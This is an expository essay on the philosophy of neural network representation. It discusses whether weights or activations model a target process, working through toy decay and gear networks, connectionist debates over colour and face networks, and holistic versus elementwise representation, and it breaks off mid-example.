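# What a Trained Network's Weights Represent

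## What it means for weights to model a process

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by training the network. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Scientists use such networks to predict the shapes of proteins and next week's weather, and commonly call the trained network a model of whatever it predicts.

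Calling a network a "model" of a process can be a weak claim or a strong one. A meteorologist who calls a network a model of the atmosphere may mean only that it forecasts well. She may also mean that its weights contain information about how air and moisture move, which a person with suitable tools could find. Evidence that the network forecasts well can leave open whether its weights contain this information.

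### Architecture, weights, activations and computed function

The units of a network stand in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a number of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the general form, which for a single layer comes to

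output = σ(W × input + b),

where W is a table of multipliers, b is a list of constants and σ is the fixed function. The most common choice of σ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A deep network applies this step over and over, with a new W and b at each layer.

The architecture specifies how many layers and units the network has, which units connect to which, and what σ is. The weights (also called "parameters") are all the multipliers and constants, taken as one long list. They stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the values that the units take while the network processes one input, and they change with the next input. The computed function is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs that a given architecture and list of weights produce.

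A network that sorts images of handwritten digits takes in 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 image, and outputs ten, one for its confidence in each digit. Even with a single layer, it has 7,850 weights, made up of 7,840 multipliers and ten constants. These weights stay the same when the input changes from an image of a seven to an image of a four, but the ten output activations change.

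A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly and feeds the activations from each step into the next, which suits processes that unfold over time. A linear network leaves out the nonlinear function σ, so it only multiplies and adds.

### Encode, run, decode

The target process is the real transformation outside the network. A network's inputs and outputs are only numbers, so anyone who claims that it models a process has to supply a rule that encodes a state of the process as input numbers and a rule that decodes output numbers into a statement about the process.

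```
 process, earlier state  ---- process runs ---->  process, later state
           |                                               ^
           | encode                                        | decode
           v                                               |
    network's input      ---- network runs ---->    network's output
```

Two routes lead from the top left corner of the diagram to the top right. The direct route applies the process P to the starting state s. The other goes down by encoding s, along by applying the computed function f, and up by decoding the result. The diagram commutes if both routes arrive at the same place for every s within some range, so that decode(f(encode(s))) = P(s). Real networks only approximate this, so the claim also needs a stated tolerance.

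The two vertical arrows need as much scrutiny as the bottom one. If a decoder ignored the network's output and solved the equations of the process itself, the diagram would commute whatever the weights were. Freeborn guards against this by limiting which "bridge principles", the rules that connect a model with its target, count as part of the system. The engineers must fix these rules when they deploy the system, not choose them afterwards to rationalise a success. The rules must also run automatically, as part of the system's ordinary work of turning situations into outputs.

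### A network for two decaying substances

A small example shows what the strong reading of "model" would look like if it were true. A sample contains one gram each of two substances that decay independently. Each hour, 90% of the first substance remains and 50% of the second. A detector measures only the total amount left.

The network is linear and recurrent, with two hidden units (units between input and output). Both units start at 1. At each step, the first multiplies its value by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. The output is the sum of the two values, because both read-out weights are 1.

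| Hour | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.854 |

The encoding matches the start of the experiment to step 0 and each hour to one update, and the decoding takes the output as grams. Under these rules, each of the network's eight weights corresponds to a fact about the sample. The multipliers 0.9 and 0.5 are the fractions of the two substances that remain after each hour. The starting values, which count as weights in this network because the input doesn't supply them, are the initial amounts. The read-out weights are the detector's sensitivities to the two substances, which happen to be equal. A recurrent layer with two units also has two multipliers that would carry a value from one unit to the other. Here they are zero, which corresponds to the fact that neither substance turns into the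 other.

Freeborn works through a similar case with a physics student in place of the network. The student describes a sample of unstable barium-137m nuclei by the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is the expected number of nuclei left and λ is a parameter, and identifies λ with the decay constant of the real nuclei. (In the same terms, the network's 0.5 per hour corresponds to a decay constant of about 0.693, and its 0.9 to one of about 0.105.) The student can justify this identification with a separate measurement of the half-life or a table of nuclear data. Training on the detector's readings provides no comparable justification, because the readings are totals and other settings of the same eight weights give exactly the same totals. The neat pairing above is possible because the example starts from the physics and builds the network to match.

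### Three things the claim can mean

"The weights model the process" can mean that the network's outputs agree with the process, that the network's internal structure corresponds to it, or that the weights are about it. Any one of these can be true when another is false, and each needs different evidence.

Output agreement is the claim that the diagram commutes. An investigator can support it without opening the network, by comparing predictions with outcomes on cases outside the training data, across the range for which the claim is supposed to hold. This makes the claim attractive but also limits it, since a plain list of the readings 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854 agrees with the detector exactly as well through hour three. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a noughts and crosses program that could predict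 every next board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and say it would be unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. A long enough list will pass any finite test, but it differs visibly from the network in that it needs a new entry for every hour, while the network gives 0.7186 at hour four with the same eight numbers. Freeborn treats that kind of growth, in step with the data rather than with the complexity of the regularity behind them, as the sign of memorisation.

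Structural correspondence further requires a mapping under which relations among parts of the network match relations among parts of the process. Li and colleagues offer a precise version for activations at some middle point in the network's computation. In their version, the network contains a model of the world if a simple function applied to those activations gives the same result as another simple function applied directly to the world. In the decay network, the first function returns the values of the two units and the second returns the two amounts. Both functions must be simple because otherwise an investigator could find a "model" in any network by choosing a suitable function of its activations.

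Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude other trivial successes. An equally simple function should not be able to extract the information from the input or the output. The decay network meets this condition for the output, because no linear function of the total recovers the two amounts. The network should also use the information the investigator finds, and the standard way to test this is to intervene. In 2017 Radford and colleagues studied a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when they held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Others have since questioned how much the unit matters to prediction, though Li and colleagues call those results unclear. The same test works on the decay network. Setting the second unit to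 zero after hour one makes the later outputs 0.81 and 0.729, which are the readings of a sample with the second substance removed.

The activations in the decay network correspond to how much of each substance is left at a given hour, and the recurrent weights correspond to how fast each substance decays. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* likewise distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of the activations that pass through it. To test whether the weights correspond to decay rates, we have to change a weight. If we raise the second substance's weight from 0.5 to 0.6, the outputs become 2, 1.5, 1.17 and 0.945, which is what the detector would read if that substance decayed that much more slowly.

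How close the match must be is partly a matter of choice, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) includes that choice in its definition. Let z stand for the hidden variables of the world that generated the data, x for the data, and Φ(x) for the network's representation of x. The representation has learned the world model "up to" a class of transformations if Φ(x) = T(z) for some T in that class, with the same T in every case. For example, suppose the hidden variables are the amounts of two substances. If the class contains only changes of units and order, each amount must have its own hidden unit, though the scale may differ. If the class also contains every reversible linear mixture, the network can meet the definition even when each hidden unit holds a blend of the two amounts. A claim that a network has recovered the hidden variables therefore means little unless we know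 which transformations were allowed.

Correspondence still does not settle what the weights are about. The same eight numbers fit two leaking water tanks with a shared gauge, or two shrinking bank balances, as well as they fit the sample. If training had produced 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9, the outputs would be 2, 1.3, 0.89, 0.637, and the network would correspond perfectly to a different, hypothetical sample. We can call the 0.8 a mistake only if we take it to be about the decay of the first substance in this sample, so aboutness differs from resemblance in allowing for misrepresentation.

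Freeborn lists three philosophical accounts of what could tie a weight to one particular process, and does not choose among them because any would serve his purpose. On Dretske's account, an internal state carries information about an external condition if it depends on that condition in a stable way. Evidence for this would come from retraining the network on samples with other decay rates to see whether the weight changes to match. On Millikan and Neander's account, correctness depends on the job that selection, learning or training shaped the state to do, so the history of the training matters most. For Dennett, treating the weight as a decay rate is warranted if it makes the network's behaviour easier to describe and predict.

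On all three accounts, a physical system can have content without a person to interpret it, and not everyone thinks that is enough for science. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, works with a tradition in which a model represents its target for the people who use it. On most versions of this view, scientists divide the model into parts and assign the parts to features of the target. Kieval argues that researchers do not do this when they apply an off-the-shelf network to scientific data. They calculate a prediction and adopt it as a conclusion about the world, but they have no shared rules for what the pieces in between stand for. He thinks a network can become a representation if its designers use theory to restrict what it may learn. His example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structure, whose architecture imposes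 the triangle inequality on its estimates of the distances between amino acids. A designer who removed the cross-connections from the decay network because neither substance turns into the other would be doing the same thing on a small scale. Such restrictions give the designer some reason to trust what training produces, though Kieval concedes that they do not show what an individual weight means.

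### Two weights and one product

Most of the difficulty of reading weights is already present in a network with two of them. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, so that y = w₂ × w₁ × x, and the task requires y = 6x. Any pair (w₁, w₂) whose product is 6 will do this, including (2, 3), (1, 6), (0.5, 12) and (−2, −3). Since all these pairs compute the same function, no input can distinguish them.

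Suppose the two-weight network models a machine in which two pairs of gears connect an input shaft to an output shaft. The first pair doubles the speed and the second triples it. With weights (2, 3), each weight matches a pair of gears. With weights (1, 6), the network predicts the output speed just as well, but its first weight matches nothing in the machine. Data from the input and output shafts can't distinguish the two networks. A sensor on the middle shaft could, because at an input speed of 1 that shaft turns at 2, while the second network's middle activation is 1. Both networks therefore have output agreement with the machine, but only the first has the natural structural correspondence. People can reasonably disagree about what the second network's weights are about. Either the weight 1 misrepresents the first pair of gears, or it was never about that pair and only the product 6 is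 about anything.

### Learning about the model and learning about the world

Kieval separates explaining what a model does from using the model to explain its target. The first, which we can call model-directed interpretation, covers which parts of the network do what and why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. The second, world-directed interpretation, is about what someone can learn about the target from the network. The same sentence about a weight can succeed as the first and fail as the second. For example, "The first multiplication leaves its input unchanged" is a true and complete account of the first step in the network with weights (1, 6), but it is false as a finding about the gears.

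The distinction rarely causes trouble with simpler statistical models. In a linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted features, each coefficient belongs to one named feature. Kieval notes that such a model stays interpretable even when it is too large for anyone to follow, because changing one feature while holding the others constant always changes the prediction predictably. Someone who understands a coefficient therefore understands part of how the model represents the world. The weights of a deep network sit between layers of other weights and often far outnumber the measured features, and the network's designers did not presume a connection between any individual weight and the target.

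This is why Kieval has a reservation about the usual tools for looking inside networks, including probes (simple functions that investigators train to extract a feature from activations) and interventions like those described above. These tools can show that a network uses some information about its target and that its predictions depend on that information. Conclusions about the atmosphere or the sample require a further premise, that the network's way of using the information matches how the process works. The two-weight example shows how easily that premise can fail even when every prediction is correct.

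A reading, as used here, is any claim that a part or property of a network corresponds to something in its own computation or in the target process. Theorists disagree about which readings are legitimate. Connectionists explain thinking in terms of networks, but some hold that the weights themselves come to resemble the domain, while others hold that only activations represent it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, attributes representation largely to the network as a whole. On another view, the weights divide into separate mechanisms, each with a distinct function. These views differ on how far behaviour determines the weights, whether networks that behave alike are also alike inside, whether accurate prediction shows that a network has learned the process, and what to do when several explanations fit the same network equally well.

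## Two views from connectionism: weights resemble the domain, or only activations represent it

Philosophers were arguing about what weights represent decades before large language models existed. The argument began within connectionism, which became prominent in cognitive science in the mid-1980s. Connectionists typically held that a network's activations represent things, and many added that its weights store its long-term knowledge, because the weights persist from one input to the next. But they had no worked-out account of how weights could represent anything. O'Brien and Opie (2006) tried to supply one in *How do connectionist networks compute?*

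### Why the weights might need content

Their argument starts from what makes a process a computation. On one common definition, a physical system computes a function if its inputs and outputs map onto those of the function. O'Brien and Opie think this definition is too broad. Every physical system that obeys laws implements some function, so a stomach would compute just as a brain does. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this consequence and finds it harmless, because what makes a system cognitive is what it computes, whereas digestion doesn't depend on what the stomach computes. O'Brien and Opie reply that cognitive scientists adopted the notion of computation to explain why only a few physical systems behave intelligently, and a notion that applies to every system can't explain that.

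The opposite mistake, in their view, is to count only symbol manipulation as computation. A physicist who plots a particle's velocity against time can find the distance travelled by measuring the area under the curve, and the acceleration by drawing tangents. This is a computation, though the curve is not a string of symbols. They therefore define a computation as a causal process that involves representations and whose course depends on what those representations are about. Digital computers qualify because their designers choose rules that fit the meanings of the symbols. Analog computers qualify because their representations are structured like the things they represent, and this structure drives the process.

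To see whether a neural network qualifies, O'Brien and Opie take a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell designed to name colours. Its input is a reflectance spectrum, a list of how much light a coloured card reflects at each of 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. Three hidden units receive this list, and five output units stand for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each card produces three hidden activations, which we can plot as a point in a three-dimensional activation space. After training, the points for each colour lie in their own region, and planes can separate the regions. The usual explanation of the network's success is that the hidden activations represent the colours, and the output units only have to register which region a point falls in.

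O'Brien and Opie object that this explanation starts after the hard part, which is getting from 61 light readings to a well-placed point. The weights between the input and the hidden layer do that. The hidden activations are a product of this step, so their content can't guide it. If the weights have no content either, the network merely associates one pattern with another, and critics would be right to call connectionism a new version of associationism, the old theory that thinking is one idea triggering the next.

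This argument seems to require more than their definition does. The input activations already represent the spectrum, and they affect where the hidden point falls, so some content shapes the process even if the weights have none. An engineer can also wire a rule into a digital computer so that it processes symbols in a way that fits their meanings, even though the rule is not itself a symbol. Weights might be rules of this kind, set by training instead of by an engineer.

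William Ramsey had already argued in 1997, in passages that O'Brien and Opie quote, that we don't have to treat weights as representations. In a conventional rule-based program, distinct parts of the system typically encode commands for distinct steps, so saying that a part represents a rule explains something. In a trained network, Ramsey argued, no individual weight encodes a command or governs a step of an algorithm, because all of the network's know-how is superimposed in the same weights. He recommended describing such networks as dynamical systems, whose states change over time according to equations, rather than as computers. We could express this view by calling weights dispositions, like the stiffness of a spring, which determines how far the spring will stretch under any load but doesn't represent the loads.

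Ramsey's comparison with explicit rules may set too strict a standard. On Martin Davies's account, roughly, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single underlying state is the common cause of all the behaviour that the rule covers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in this sense. The common cause could presumably involve many weights, so a network might tacitly know a rule even though no single weight encodes it. Someone would still have to find the common cause, and overlapping know-how makes that difficult.

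### What the colour network's weights mirror

O'Brien and Opie answered Ramsey with an experiment. They began by training 20 networks on the five-colour task to nearly 100% accuracy, and correlated the hidden-layer weights of every pair, 190 pairs in all. The correlations scattered around an average of zero. Since the networks had no simple relationship to one another, O'Brien and Opie thought it unlikely that each had a simple relationship to the world of colours. (The test is a harsh one. It compares weights position by position, but the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so two networks with the same hidden units in a different order could score poorly.)

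They then looked for a subtler resemblance in fan-ins, their term for the list of weights on all the connections into one hidden unit. In the colour network, a fan-in has 61 entries, one for each wavelength, so we can plot it like a spectrum and compare the two shapes. For this analysis they trained new networks on an easier task, with only three colours and about 25 cards of each. In the network they present as typical, one hidden unit's fan-in has much the same shape as the average spectrum of the red cards, and the other two fan-ins match the averages for green and blue. O'Brien and Opie call this a structural resemblance because the two share a pattern of relations. Where red cards reflect more light at one wavelength than at another, the weight for the first wavelength also tends to be larger.

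The resemblance matters to their argument because of how a hidden unit uses its fan-in. The unit's sum of products is the dot product of its input and its fan-in. For inputs of equal overall strength, this sum is largest when the input has the same shape as the fan-in. Suppose a spectrum had three readings, for short, medium and long wavelengths, and a hidden unit had the fan-in (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). A red card with the spectrum (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) would give 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.77, while a blue card with the spectrum (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) would give only 0.23. The fan-in therefore acts as a filter for red, though an imperfect one, since a white card that reflects 0.9 at every wavelength would give 1.08 because it is bright. But the white card would also score highly on the filters for green and blue, so the three activations together would still distinguish it from a red card.

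If O'Brien and Opie are right, Ramsey looked for meaning in individual weights when it lies in the shape of a whole fan-in, and the network succeeds because of that shape. But their evidence is thin. They show only one network, judge the resemblance by eye from the plots, and use exactly as many hidden units as colours.

In *Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis supervised by Opie and O'Brien, Townsend (2023) repeated the comparison with five colours and hidden layers of several sizes. With five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled the average spectrum of a colour and others did not. With two, three, four or 25 hidden units there was no clear resemblance, and some fan-ins had erratic shapes that matched nothing obvious in the task. The lack of resemblance with three hidden units is particularly awkward for O'Brien and Opie's view, because they set out to explain a network with three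 hidden units and five colours.

Townsend also compared the shapes by eye, and in only a handful of networks, but there is a simple reason to expect this result. A network with two hidden units can't give each of five colours its own filter, so at least some units have to respond to mixtures. Even with enough units, the training doesn't reward one filter per colour. One linear hidden unit could respond to red plus green and another to red minus green, and the next layer could recover red by adding the two responses and halving the sum. Townsend suggests that the shapes of the average spectra may be spread across the fan-ins in complicated combinations. If so, the weights would still contain information about the spectra, but we couldn't explain how they work by saying that each fan-in looks like a colour.

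Where the resemblance holds, the weights resemble the training data. The average red spectrum is a property of a set of cards. The target process is how a human observer looks at a card and judges it to be red. The fan-ins have the shape of typical inputs to that process, but we learn little from them about how eyes and brains get from the input to the judgement.

### Churchland and the geometry of activations

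In Paul Churchland's mature view, what a pattern of activation represents depends on where it lies in activation space relative to the patterns for other things. One of his examples, which Townsend describes, is a face-recognition network trained on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 photographs without a face. Its hidden activations fall into a region for faces and a region for everything else, and the face region divides into male and female parts. The average of the points in a category is its prototype. Points near the prototype represent typical members of the category, and a point midway between the male and female prototypes represents a face of ambiguous gender. For Churchland, weights matter only because they produce this arrangement, so two networks with very different weights can share a concept if their arrangements match.

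Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland couldn't say when two arrangements match. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) quotes the core of their argument. Churchland held that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. If one network has three hidden units and another has ten, or if the first unit does a different job in each, we can't compare positions until we know what each dimension means.

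Laakso and Cottrell replied by comparing the distances between activation vectors instead of their positions. They show the same m stimuli to both networks, record the hidden activations, and calculate the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network. This gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances for each network, and they then calculate the correlation between the two lists. The comparison doesn't depend on what the dimensions mean, because the distances stay the same if we rotate, reflect or shift the whole arrangement. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either, because a distance is a single number in any space.

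Correlation also ignores overall scale. Suppose that in one network the points for red and purple are 1 apart, purple and green 2.5, and red and green 3, while in a larger network the same distances are 2, 5 and 6. The second triangle has the same shape at twice the size, so the correlation is 1. Churchland had proposed a measure that divides the difference between each pair of corresponding distances by their sum, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. This measure gives the two triangles a similarity of only 0.67. He later adopted Laakso and Cottrell's method as his answer to Fodor and Lepore.

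In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units on the five-colour task and varied the form of the input. Some networks received the light readings as decimals, some as binary digits, and some as smooth bumps of activity across small groups of units. Others received each colour sample's serial number in the dataset instead of its spectrum. The numbers were still informative because the samples were ordered by colour. Laakso and Cottrell thought of these encodings as the sense organs of different species. They trained five networks on each encoding, from different random starting weights. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the spectrum.

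Their second experiment kept only the decimals and a version of the serial numbers, and varied the hidden layer from one to ten units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, distances between hidden activations had an average correlation of 0.93 across networks of different sizes with the same encoding. These distances had average correlations of only 0.23 with distances between the decimal inputs and 0.33 with distances between the serial numbers, so the hidden layers were not simply copying their inputs.

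These results meet the narrow version of Fodor and Lepore's challenge, because they show how to compare networks whose dimensions have no agreed meaning. They are weaker evidence that different "species" share concepts. The three encodings of the spectrum were similar from the start, which surprised Laakso and Cottrell. The decimals and the bumps had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary digits had correlations of about 0.6 with both. When the inputs were different, as with the decimals and the serial numbers, the correlation between hidden layers in the second experiment was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably due to shorter training. Another possibility is that a serial number contains little information about which reds reflect light in similar ways, which gives the network little basis for arranging the reds relative to each other. Either way, networks can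 learn the same colour names and still arrange the colours differently.

### Similar patterns and similar meanings

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Laakso and Cottrell had answered a different question. Each dimension of an activation space is the activity of one unit, whereas each dimension of a space of concepts is a property, such as hardness or weight. Similar patterns of activity in networks of different sizes show that the networks are in similar physical states. Showing that these states mean similar things takes a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore say Churchland never gave. Believing that all mental states are physical doesn't supply this argument, because it doesn't tell us which physical similarities preserve meaning.

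Fodor and Lepore illustrate the problem with two people's concepts of a rock. The first person has only three dimensions for thinking about things, which run from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. The second has these and several more, including one for how animate a thing is, and believes that rocks are fairly animate. The two agree about rocks on every dimension they share, but it would be odd to conclude that they have the same concept. Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is comatose.

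Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Laakso and Cottrell. Fodor and Lepore treat the proposal as fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, as Churchland sometimes described it, but comparing distances doesn't require one space to fit inside the other. Fodor and Lepore's main point still applies, because Laakso and Cottrell's method needs an experimenter to label each point with the stimulus that produced it, and only these labels connect the geometry to colours. The same triangle of distances could describe three tastes or three musical notes, just as the numbers in the decay network could describe two leaking tanks.

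Researchers can sometimes recover the labels from the geometry. Townsend describes a brain-imaging study in which Raizada and Connolly removed the labels from one person's patterns of brain activity and tried to recover them. They tried every possible labelling and chose the one whose pattern of similarities best matched those of other people. Across six people and eight categories of stimulus, they labelled 44 of 48 patterns correctly. This is impressive evidence that people's brains arrange things similarly, but the researchers knew in advance which eight categories they had to assign.

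### Where the shared geometry breaks down

Two networks' lists of distances can be strongly correlated simply because both networks put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. This can happen even if one network puts Ann nearest to Bob and the other puts her nearest to Carol. To test whether the networks shared more than this, Townsend added two narrower comparisons, one using only the distances between the prototypes of different people and one using only the distances between photographs of the same person.

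The networks learned to name the people in two collections of photographs, the CAFE dataset (8 photographs each of 10 people) and the Yale dataset (11 each of 15 people). Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units on each dataset, and another 105 on each with 5 to 25 hidden units. The average correlations between networks were as follows.

| Hidden units | Dataset | All photographs | Between people | Within one person |
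|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | CAFE | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80 | Yale | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 to 25 | CAFE | 0.83 | 0.07 | under 0.1 |
| 5 to 25 | Yale | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

All these networks were at least 91% accurate on photographs they had not trained on, but the smaller ones had almost nothing in common except which photographs they grouped together. If the content of a face concept depends on its distances from other face concepts, as Churchland thought, then these networks recognised the same people without sharing concepts of them. According to Townsend, the result fits better with Nicholas Shea's 2007 view that each cluster of activations has its own content, whatever its position relative to other clusters.

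The experiment doesn't show that small size caused the low correlations. The networks with 80 hidden units were all the same size, while the smaller ones varied, so the low correlations might come from comparing unlike networks. But Townsend's 660 colour networks, trained to classify spectra by hue, lightness or saturation, varied just as much in size, and those with the same task still arranged their prototypes in very similar ways. The arrangements also matched the Munsell system, a standard three-dimensional ordering of colours based on human judgement. A likely reason is that colours have a natural order, which the task and the spectra both reflect, while nothing in the task of naming ten people requires Ann to be closer to Bob than to Carol. Recent theorems give conditions under which networks must share a geometry, but these face networks show that good performance alone doesn't guarantee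 it.

### Whether the network uses the correspondence

Critics object that a determined investigator can find a correspondence between almost any two structures. Shea has defended a stricter requirement, that a structural correspondence gives a system content only if the system exploits it. Shea's earlier *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) makes a related claim, that a useful account of the vehicles of content (the physical states or structures that carry it) must map onto causal processes inside the system. Mallory's version of the requirement is that a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things only if some operation in the system acts on the relation between the vehicles.

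Churchland's view has trouble meeting this requirement. A simple feedforward network, in which activity passes once from input to output, handles one input at a time. While the colour network processes a red card, the activations for a purple card don't exist, so nothing in the network can respond to the distance between the two. The output layer only registers which region the current point falls in. Townsend accepts that his colour networks make no explicit use of the relations between categories, and describes them as information that something else could extract.

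O'Brien and Opie's fan-ins meet the requirement better. The weights in a fan-in are all present at once, and the dot product depends on their relative sizes, which match the average spectrum. So the requirement counts in favour of the weights in their three-colour network, rather than exposing them as mere dispositions. Ramsey could still say that the stiffness of a spring also affects everything the spring does. To answer him, O'Brien and Opie would have to show that the network succeeds because the weights match the spectrum. They could test this by distorting one fan-in away from the average for red and seeing whether the network becomes worse at red in particular, but they report no such test. Townsend's networks could also name colours with fan-ins that resembled no colour, so this kind of resemblance can't explain in general how such networks succeed.

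Mallory argues that the answer depends on the architecture. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Components called attention heads then compare the embeddings of different pieces by taking their dot products. A transformer therefore acts on relations between activations, and these relations can represent relations between things. Recurrent networks, as Mallory describes them, compress their input into a single hidden state and have no operation that compares embeddings. Adding structure to their activations would therefore not by itself produce structural representation.

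For this reason Mallory rejects the assumption that a network must represent in only one way. He separates the contents of weights from those of activations, and he distinguishes several formats within a language model. Some features correspond to directions in the embedding space, while other content lies in the distances that attention heads calculate. Some of the codes that stand for pieces of text are arbitrary labels that don't resemble what they mean. Mallory has also dropped the requirement that each vehicle have a different content. Several vehicles can now stand for the same thing, as long as the relations between vehicles still match those between the things they represent. This helps with overparameterised networks, such as one with 25 hidden units for five colours, where a one-to-one pairing wouldn't work.

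In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks what a structural account would need in order to justify saying that language models represent anything. Williams reviews a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021) of three language models trained only on text. They compared the models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional space of perceived colours, and found that the two corresponded in structure. This is the kind of result Churchland's view leads us to expect, here from systems that have never received a spectrum as input. By Mallory's standard, someone would still have to show that the models use the distances between these activations for something.

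### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides can agree that the weights cause the activations. They disagree about whether we need to say what the weights represent to explain why the activations are the right ones. Someone who sides with Ramsey can point to training, which adjusted the weights until the activations fell in the right places. O'Brien and Opie can reply that this explains where the weights came from but not why they also work for a card that was not in the training set, and that to explain this we need to know what the filters respond to. Ramsey's side can accept this and still deny that a filter represents anything, so more experiments may not settle the disagreement.

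Another disagreement is about how general an account of content should be. One of Shea's criteria, in Townsend's summary, is that an account should abstract away from the weights of individual networks and describe something that networks trained on the same task can share. The 20 colour networks with uncorrelated weights make this criterion attractive, because such networks seem to share the geometry of their activations. On this view, the weights are one of many ways to produce that geometry. But predicting how a particular network will treat an unusual card requires details of its weights, which this account leaves out.

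The two sides also disagree about whether a network represents anything at rest, when it has no input and therefore weights but no activations. If only activations represent, the network at rest represents nothing, and saying that the colour network "knows" colours can only mean that it would produce the right activations if given a spectrum. If the weights also represent, the network has this knowledge even at rest, and we should be able to find it without running the network. A plot of three fan-ins was enough to find it in O'Brien and Opie's example, but such plots were not enough in most of the networks that Townsend plotted.

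## Representation by the whole network, and the case against it

Townsend's colour networks could name colours even when none of their fan-ins resembled a colour. A natural response is to stop looking for parts that stand for things and say that a network represents its target only as a whole.

A small network that Freeborn trained on the shape of a ring doughnut shows how this could be true. The network takes the three coordinates of a point and outputs an estimate of

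F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49.

F is zero on the surface of the doughnut, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else. Along a straight line through the middle, F is −0.49 at x = −2, 3.51 at x = 0 and −0.49 at x = 2, because the line passes through dough, then the hole, then dough again. Freeborn trained the network on 262,144 points, each labelled with its value of F. The points where the trained network outputs zero form a surface, and a separate program calculated that this surface has one hole, like the doughnut.

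None of the network's 4,481 weights represents the hole. No single training example contains it either, since a label gives only the value of F at one point. The hole is a property of the function the network computes, and someone can find it by evaluating that function at enough points, without looking at the weights. Any other weights that computed the same function would produce the same hole.

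It is less clear whether the system or the human investigator finds the topology. In one note Freeborn counts the program that extracts the surface as part of the system, but in another he treats it as the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the network supplies values of F and the investigator works out the topology.

### Interpreted ends and an uninterpreted middle

Duede defends a view of this kind for the deep networks that scientists use. He distinguishes two conceptions of representation that he thinks people often confuse. Engineers use a functional conception, calling a hidden layer's activations a "representation" because of their role inside the network, where later layers work on them instead of on the raw input. Philosophers of science use a relational conception, calling a model a representation because it stands for something outside itself. A hidden layer can play its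 role in the network without standing for any particular thing in the world.

His argument for relational representation starts from the inputs and outputs, whose meanings scientists decide before training. In a network that forecasts temperature, one input might be this morning's air pressure at a certain weather station, and the output might be tomorrow's temperature there. The network therefore computes a function that relates quantities in the world, correctly or incorrectly. But nobody assigns meanings to the weights, and training adjusts them only for their joint effect on the output. So the meaning of the inputs and outputs gives us no reason to think that each weight has a meaning too.

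The wording of Duede's thesis has changed. In the 2023 version, Duede concluded that deep networks are best understood as highly idealised models. In the 2025 revision, Duede concludes instead that their capacity to represent is "largely global", and that in general we have no good reason to believe that they contain "locally semantically decomposable representations", meaning ones made of parts with stable meanings of their own. This claim is about our evidence, so finding such parts could overturn it. The words "largely" and "in general" also allow for exceptions.

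The argument from the two ends seems to establish little by itself. The bare list of readings in the decay example also has interpreted inputs and outputs, so it would represent the sample as a whole in the same sense. Crediting a network with more than this requires a further condition, such as Freeborn's test for memorisation.

### A regression coefficient and a network weight

Freiesleben, König, Molnar and Tejero-Cantero (2024) give general terms for this contrast in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. A model is elementwise representational if each of its elements stands for something in the phenomenon. It is holistically representational if the whole model stands for the phenomenon but its elements need not stand for anything. The decay network was designed to be elementwise, and the doughnut network is holistic.

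Linear regression is the standard example of an elementwise model. Suppose a botanist records how many centimetres some seedlings grow in a month, along with their daily hours of light and weekly litres of water, and fits the equation

growth = 1 + 2 × light + 3 × water.

If average growth depends on light and water in this additive way, the 2 has a meaning of its own. Among seedlings that get the same amount of water, those with an extra hour of light grow 2 cm more on average. But if light helped only well-watered seedlings, the effect of an extra hour would vary with the water, and no single number could describe it. Buijsman and Durán (2024) draw the same contrast in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, pointing out that regression models still contain representations of physical quantities, while deep networks contain no explicit ones.

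Now suppose the botanist uses a network that takes only the hours of light and has two hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, light)
unit 2 = max(0, light − 3)
growth = 2 × unit 1 − 1.5 × unit 2.

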